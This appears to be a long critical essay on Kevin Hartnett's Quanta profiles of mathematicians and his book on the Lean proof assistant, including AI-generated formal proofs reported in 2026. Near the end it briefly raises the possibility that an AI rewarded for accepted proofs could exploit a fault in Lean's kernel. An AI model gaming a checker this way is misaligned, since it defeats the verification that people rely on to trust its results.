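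In Quanta Magazine's *At 17, Hannah Cairo Solved a Major Math Mystery* (2025), Hartnett compares this to music in a strangely shaped room, which can get very loud but only in certain spots. The comparison is easy to remember, but it leaves out the straight lines, so a reader can't tell which rule Cairo's wave broke. She made the pieces of her wave reinforce each other on a fractal-like set that no line meets for long. The energy exceeds the limit by a factor that grows slowly, like the logarithm of the region's size, but any unlimited growth disproves a conjecture that requires a fixed constant.

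Hartnett builds the profile around confinement. Cairo was homeschooled in the Bahamas, felt isolated, and described mathematics to him as another world that she could enter just by thinking. Longreads highlighted his sentence about mathematics as an escape when it recommended the piece. The account is moving and fairly reported, but Hartnett's own details show that isolation explains less of the result than his opening implies. By the time Cairo met the problem, she had worked with two remote tutors, joined mathematics circles in Chicago and Berkeley, and spent a year in university classes. The problem came from Ruixiang Zhang's graduate course at Berkeley, where he set a simplified version as homework and invited students to take it further. She kept bringing him ideas, and he kept telling her they didn't work. The University of Maryland's *This Teen Solved a 40-Year-Old Math Mystery* also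 describes her consulting Zhang during months of attempts.

### Jacob Tsimerman and the wish to be first

Jacob Tsimerman's temperament is very different from Williams's. He told Hartnett that truth and beauty are there when you zoom out, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* appeared on 23 July 2026, when Tsimerman won a Fields Medal. Hartnett follows the desire to win through Tsimerman's whole career, then asks what will happen to it if machines start solving problems first.

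The best-known result in the profile is the proof of the André-Oort conjecture. Hartnett introduces it with graphs that pass through points with whole-number coordinates. He explains that a few such points may be accidental, but many are a sign of hidden structure. This conveys the spirit of the conjecture but isn't quite right, because an ordinary curve like y = x² + 1 passes through infinitely many of them. A better example uses roots of unity, which are numbers such as −1 that give 1 when raised to some power. If a curve in the plane contains infinitely many points whose coordinates are both roots of unity, then at least part of it must have a very simple equation, such as xy = 1 or x² = y³. The line x + y = 1 has no such equation, and it contains only two of these points. André-Oort makes a similar claim about higher-dimensional spaces in which each point represents a whole mathematical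 object, and the special points represent objects with unusually many symmetries.

The roots of unity also show how the proof works. If the curve's equation has whole-number coefficients and a special point lies on the curve, so does every point in its Galois orbit, the set of points produced by applying the symmetries of the number system to it. For a root of unity whose nth power is the first to equal 1, the size of the orbit grows almost as fast as n. A curve that contains one special point with a large n therefore contains many others.

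Jonathan Pila's method gives an upper limit. If we write each coordinate as a fraction of a full turn around a circle, the special points become points with rational coordinates. Pila and Alex Wilkie had proved that a curve of this kind contains fewer of those than any fixed power of n, unless part of it is a straight line. For large n, the orbit would have more points than this limit allows. So either the curve has only finitely many special points, or it contains a straight piece, which translates back into an equation like xy = 1.

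Showing that the orbits are large is much harder in the setting of André-Oort, and Tsimerman worked on this part of the problem. His adviser at Princeton, Peter Sarnak, had also taught Pila and introduced the two in 2010. Tsimerman's dissertation combined their ideas to prove an important special case, and in 2021 he, Pila and Ananth Shankar posted a proof of the full conjecture. Hartnett explains the orbits clearly but omits Pila's upper limit, so it isn't clear from the profile why having many points would prove anything.

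He also mentions a group based in France that had proved André-Oort assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he calls one of the great unsolved problems. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. If their proof covers the number systems the group needed, Tsimerman's theorem now has a second proof.

Much of the life story is about how Tsimerman managed his wish to win. He got most of the problems wrong at his first Canadian Mathematical Olympiad, then practised five hours a day instead of doing his homework. After a perfect score at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad, he retired from competition because he could only spoil his record. At Princeton, Sarnak gave him hard problems one at a time. Tsimerman would come back months later with nothing, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak thought that failing teaches a student where the difficulties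 lie.

For years Tsimerman tried not to think about the Fields Medal, afraid it would become an obsession. About two years before he won, he gave in and dropped the small projects he enjoyed for work he thought the committee would value, including months of dense calculation with Arul Shankar that he had long put off. Hartnett gets him to say plainly that he sacrificed enjoyment for the prize. This is the most revealing passage in the piece, because few prizewinners admit that a prize changed what they studied.

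The last part of the profile is about Tsimerman's fears about AI. He predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for a career that may not exist. He has also moved part of his research to AI safety, where he thinks proofs could help ensure that systems of AI agents don't act in unintended ways. He fears that people who enjoy mathematics mainly for solving problems may not want to continue once machines do it better. Hartnett also includes the views of sceptics and of people such as Tao who see AI as a powerful assistant, but nobody in the profile responds to Tsimerman's fears. Sarnak, Pila and Tsimerman's collaborator Benjamin Bakker discuss only his career and his mathematics.

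Hartnett writes, a little inaccurately, that AI was struggling with school competition problems as recently as 2025, the year it reached Olympiad gold. Tsimerman's forecast looks much less extreme after the Riemann proof than it did in July. His worry about motive may not apply to everyone, since Williams, who avoids races, might lose less.

### Setbacks, unusual starts and shared credit

The profiles of Huh and Cairo include similar stories of rejection. Huh applied to about a dozen graduate schools and got into one. The University of Michigan turned him down, then a year later invited him to lecture on Read's conjecture and asked him to transfer. Cairo applied to ten. Six rejected her for lacking a degree, administrators at two more overruled the mathematicians who wanted her, and two accepted her. Hartnett writes most about failure at mathematics itself in the Tsimerman profile and least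 in the one on Williams, whose worries are mainly about combining research with a family and joining a Harvard department with no tenured women. Since all five had succeeded by the time Hartnett wrote about them, their failures tend to read as preparation. Sarnak may well be right about the value of getting stuck, but to test that, one would need to hear from students who stayed stuck as well as from his star student.

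Hartnett explains late and early starts in much the same way. Huh came to mathematics late and so, on this account, didn't know which approaches were supposed to be off limits. Cairo had finished calculus by 11, and she credits learning alone with making her see mathematics differently. Both explanations may be true, but the evidence is mostly what people say in hindsight. Tsimerman's career makes it harder to believe that outsiders have a special advantage, because he had a very conventional training for a prodigy and also made his name by applying tools from one field to another.

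The profiles vary in how they treat collaborators. The one on Huh is the most generous. In it, Hartnett quotes both Katz and Adiprasito and explains what each contributed. In the Tsimerman profile, he gives the final proof of André-Oort one sentence and doesn't say how the three collaborators divided the work. The first version also named the wrong Shankar as a co-author, which Quanta had to correct. None of the five profiles reports a dispute over credit, though there may not have been any. Birkar, Christopher Hacon, James McKernan and Paolo Cascini wrote an important paper together in 2006, and Hacon and McKernan later won the $3 million Breakthrough Prize partly for that work. In the Birkar profile, Hartnett doesn't ask the obvious question of why only two of the four won.

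He also sometimes leaves out large facts about his subjects. His long account of June Huh's unusual path never mentions that Huh dropped out of high school. When Huh won the Fields Medal in 2022, another Quanta writer, Jordana Cepelewicz (2022), put that fact in the title of her profile, *June Huh, high school dropout, wins the Fields Medal*.

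## The book on Lean and public statements about AI in mathematics

Hartnett kept writing for Quanta after he left the staff, though less often. Quanta published his article "To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches" on 15 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out. It covered two papers on machine learning and mathematics, which Quanta presented as a blueprint for language models that could reason better. Two months later he wrote about a computer-assisted proof that filling an infinite grid takes 15 different numbers if two copies of any number n must lie more than n steps apart. He published little in 2024 and 2025, when he was probably busy with the book. His latest dated article for Quanta is the Tsimerman profile of July 2026.

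Hartnett wrote about Lean in 2020 and 2021. According to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, a write-up of a podcast interview, he returned to the subject because Lean had "achieved escape velocity" by late 2023.

### From software to mathematics

*The Proof in the Code* is about Lean, a tool for mathematics that was invented to check software. Its inventor, Leo de Moura, wanted to be certain that programs such as Word and Windows did what they were supposed to do. Programmers usually test a program and fix whatever breaks, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. A proof covers every possible input, and a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them.

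*The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, a Science News review of the book, relays Hartnett's comparison between a gap in a proof and a bug in a program. The comparison is a good way to explain why mathematicians could use the same tool as programmers, but it has a limit, since a program is often still useful with a bug in it and a theorem isn't established until the gap in its proof is filled.

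Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University was Lean's first user, according to the book. Hales, who attended Avigad's Lean seminar in 2015, adds that Johannes Hölzl and Avigad's student Mario Carneiro started Mathlib in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. Hales also appears in the book. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, but the referees for a leading journal spent years on the proof before concluding that they couldn't certify it. Hales and his colleagues then spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof, which they wrote in older proof assistants rather than Lean.

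Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London became Lean's most vocal advocate. When he was preparing problems for his undergraduates, he had to prove in Lean that 2 is not equal to 1. This kind of tedium put mathematicians off, and so did the small size of Lean's library, Mathlib. They had little reason to use Lean until Mathlib covered their subjects, but they had to write the code for that themselves. New versions of Lean also kept breaking old definitions and theorems, which volunteers then had to repair. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow picked out this detail in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

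In 2018 Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot began translating perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze had introduced a few years earlier, into Lean. The work took months and many thousands of lines. It produced essentially a definition, with no new theorem about the spaces, but it showed sceptical colleagues that Lean could express current research. The book also covers Scholze's challenge to the Lean community to check a proof, which Hartnett had reported in 2021. Breaking Math's hosts write that Scholze issued the challenge "not because he doubted it", but slides from Lean (2026) quote him as having "some small lingering doubts". Commelin's team made only minor corrections, and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

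AI companies became interested because Lean gave them a large stock of correct mathematics and an automatic way to check new proofs. Hartnett follows this interest as far as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for Olympiad problems, and ends the story at a mathematics conference in Seattle in January 2025. By October 2026, Mathlib had nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors.

### How Terence Tao divided a proof among strangers

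On 8 June 2026, Quanta ran an excerpt from the book under the title *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. It shows better than anything else Hartnett has written why a proof assistant changes how people work together.

In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help solve a mathematical problem in the comments on his blog. Dozens of people did, and they published the result under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Tao joined in and later led several similar projects, but he saw that as more strangers contribute, they make more mistakes, and somebody has to read everything to find them.

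Tao started learning Lean in October 2023 by formalizing a short proof of his own. He expected this to take a week, but it took nearly a month. The hard steps were easy to formalize, but he had to search Mathlib for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. He also had to specify whether each 3 was a natural number, an integer or a real number.

His next project was much bigger. With Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners, he had just proved the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), which is about sumsets. A set's sumset contains every number you can get by adding two of its members. Hartnett's example is the numbers 1 to 10, whose sums take only 17 values because so many coincide. (Mathematicians normally also add each number to itself, which makes 19.) Hartnett describes the conjecture as the claim that a set with a small sumset must contain long arithmetic progressions,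 such as 7, 10, 13, 16.

That is roughly right for whole numbers, but the proof Tao wanted to formalize was about strings of 0s and 1s, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the same string twice leads back to the start, so no progression there has more than two terms. The pattern in this setting is a subgroup, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members, such as 000, 011, 101 and 110. The theorem is that if a set's sumset is at most K times as large as the set, then the set can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than the set.

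On 13 November 2023, Tao asked for volunteers in an online Lean chat group. Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, had set up a plan that divided the proof into 13 sections. Tao then broke each section into lemmas, smaller results that lead up to the theorem. A lemma in an ordinary paper might take 20 lines to prove, but he aimed for lemmas that took five.

One lemma gives the entropy of a uniform random variable. Entropy measures uncertainty. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each possible value by log(1/p) and adds the results. If N values are equally likely, each contributes (1/N) × log N, so the total is log N. Proving this requires no knowledge of sumsets. Paul Lezeau, another doctoral student, took on the lemma when Tao posted a list of 22 lemmas on 22 November.

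Lean makes this division of labour safe in two ways. A person can state a lemma and type the word "sorry" in place of its proof. Others can use the lemma immediately, while Lean records that the proof is missing. When a volunteer sends in a proof, Lean checks it, so Tao doesn't have to know or trust the volunteer. He still has to state the lemmas correctly and make sure that together they give the theorem. De Moura compares the mathematician's role to a program manager's, according to the Simons Foundation. By the end of November Tao was writing little code himself and had more volunteers than tasks. Kim Morrison finished one of his last requests in 46 minutes, and the whole project took three weeks.

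Commelin doubted that others could repeat this, because Tao's fame had attracted so much help. He also pointed out that universities didn't reward young mathematicians for such work. Tao offered to mention it in reference letters, which helps the people on his project but does little to change how universities treat such work in general.

Hartnett then turns to Tao's Equational Theories project, which began in September 2024. Tao listed 4,694 algebraic laws, such as x + y = y + x, and asked which of them imply which others, making about 22 million questions. To show that one law doesn't imply another, mathematicians need only find a single operation that obeys the first and breaks the second. For example, suppose the "product" of two moves in rock-paper-scissors is the winner. The order doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But (rock × paper) × scissors is scissors, while rock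 × (paper × scissors) is rock, so it isn't associative.

A set with an operation like this is called a magma. Hartnett writes that a law that fails for magmas can't imply more complex laws, but the method doesn't work that way. He also leaves out why the method was so fast. A magma that satisfies 500 of the laws but not the other 4,194 settles 500 × 4,194 questions at once, or about 2.1 million. Volunteers resolved more than 99 percent of the questions within days.

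The last few were much harder, and four were still open at the end of March 2025. Lean dates the project's completion to December 2025. The mathematician John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time", though he later admitted that it had turned up one structure he hadn't seen before. Hartnett reports this fairly but ends with Tao's own view that the project succeeded as a demonstration. Quanta's headline is misleading, since people did most of the work in the PFR project and the automated provers in Equational Theories were not language models.

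### Reviews and a shared funder

Reviewers liked the book. Publishers Weekly had no reservations. Kirkus Reviews called it "largely accessible" but warned that it helps to know some mathematical terms. The Science News reviewer found the jumps in time confusing and wasn't always sure why a character or anecdote mattered. Some of this is probably due to the subject, since many people in many places developed Lean. Hartnett described the book to Publishers Weekly as "fundamentally a character-driven book".

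MrHonner, a mathematics teacher, recommended the book in *Book Review* as an introduction to AI-assisted mathematics. It is better as a history of what came before. Fortnow liked the chapters on big formalization projects best, but noted that Hartnett stops before mathematicians began to worry about AI. None of these reviewers examined the mathematical explanations closely.

The excerpt shouldn't count as an independent endorsement. The Simons Foundation funds the magazine and owns Quanta Books, which published the book with Farrar, Straus and Giroux. Both the magazine and the imprint describe themselves as editorially independent. A note under the excerpt names the publisher but not the common funder. Readers of an admiring chapter about Tao might also have wanted to know that the same imprint is due to publish a book by him in October 2026, which the foundation announced in *Quanta Books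 Releases The Proof in the Code*.

### Hartnett's views on AI and Lean

Hartnett gave his clearest statement on AI in the April 2026 Publishers Weekly interview. He said that language models can search for possible proofs, which Lean then checks. He thought it even more important that Lean can help train the models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many proofs, Lean accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs like the accepted ones. No person has to grade the attempts, and fluent but invalid arguments receive no reward.

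He also said that Lean can check that AI-written code works and "isn't riddled with errors or security flaws". This claim is a little too strong, because a proof rules out only the flaws the specification covers.

He added that when he started writing the book two years earlier, Lean and AI "had nothing to do with each other." His own reporting contradicts this. In 2020 he wrote about an Olympiad challenge whose organisers wanted an AI system to work in Lean, and AlphaProof reached silver-medal level only a few months after he started the book.

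He went further in the Simons Foundation's announcement, where he called Lean "arguably the biggest shift in how mathematicians worked" in the subject's history. That seems doubtful for the years the book covers, when most mathematicians had never used Lean, and algebraic notation was surely a bigger shift.

Noah Giansiracusa, one of the hosts of Breaking Math, had praised the book for its publisher, Quanta Books, but he raised a serious objection with Hartnett. He said Lean might end up like chaos theory, which caused great excitement and then became one specialty among many, ignored by the 90 percent of mathematicians who don't need it. Hartnett's reply is known mainly from the hosts' paraphrase. According to them, he said that AI will soon produce more mathematics than people can check, so some kind of formal verification will become necessary, whether or not the tool is Lean.

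The reply is partly a concession. It gives a reason to expect machine checking to spread, but not for most mathematicians to learn Lean. Fortnow says that, as of September 2026, people no longer need to write Lean code because AI can do it for them, which suggests that both men were partly right.

### The predictions and the events of 2026

In April, Hartnett was asked whether Lean could make discoveries. He named three start-ups, Math Inc., Harmonic and Axiom, that were combining it with AI to solve open problems. He said none of their results were "shaking the field" yet, but the trend towards bigger discoveries was clear. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published the same month, had a more dramatic headline and put the tipping point in the summer of 2025. Hartnett's caution was reasonable at the time, because nobody had used AI to solve a famous open problem.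 AI had helped to solve some of the many problems left by Paul Erdős, and in March Math Inc. had formalized a known proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

His assessment was out of date within five months. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days. At the pace of the Kepler project, about 25,000 lines per work-year, people would have needed 520 work-years. That estimate is somewhat high, because AI tends to write long-winded proofs (Math Inc.'s sphere-packing code shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after editing). Even so, AI had taken over the tedious labour that the people in Hartnett's book spent years persuading others to do. Fortnow remarks that the announcement "hardly caused a stir".

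Four days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and released a Lean proof with it. OpenAI proved that, under a suitable outside force, the equations for a flowing liquid can break down even if the flow starts out smooth. It posted 722 papers in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Hartnett was right about the direction, but the major results came mainly from the largest AI companies, not the start-ups he had named.

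The events also partly support his view that machine checking would become necessary. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results from his work with Levent Alpöge. He held back another result because Lean had not finished verifying it. Fortnow thinks mathematicians are starting to use Lean as a time-stamp, to establish that they have a theorem before they write it up for people to understand. But more than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without any Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of these because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a formal check catches.

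### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean check establishes only the formal statement, which can differ from the intended one, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena, Buzzard's blog. The same November post gives real cases from OpenAI's release, which included Lean code for about 290 theorems. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code establishes only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily think the main result had been checked.

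Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. AI wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions needed just to understand the statement. They include the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those definitions.

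According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If an error in a definition removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof. This reasoning is good but doesn't cover definitions that are too broad. Such a definition would add groups that don't belong, and the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would remain true. In the worst case, a definition that fitted every group would make the theorem trivial.

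Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. It compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel can also have faults, and De Moura published an analysis of one in August 2026. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such a fault, which is a good reason to check important proofs with a second kernel, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann hypothesis.

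Even if all of this goes well, a person who can't read Lean is at a disadvantage. One of Fortnow's readers objected to his remark about leaving the code to AI, writing that unless you know Lean, "you don't know what you have formalized."

The same problem arises with software, as Hartnett discussed with Breaking Math. Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Lean can't detect the missing requirement because it checks the program only against the specification.
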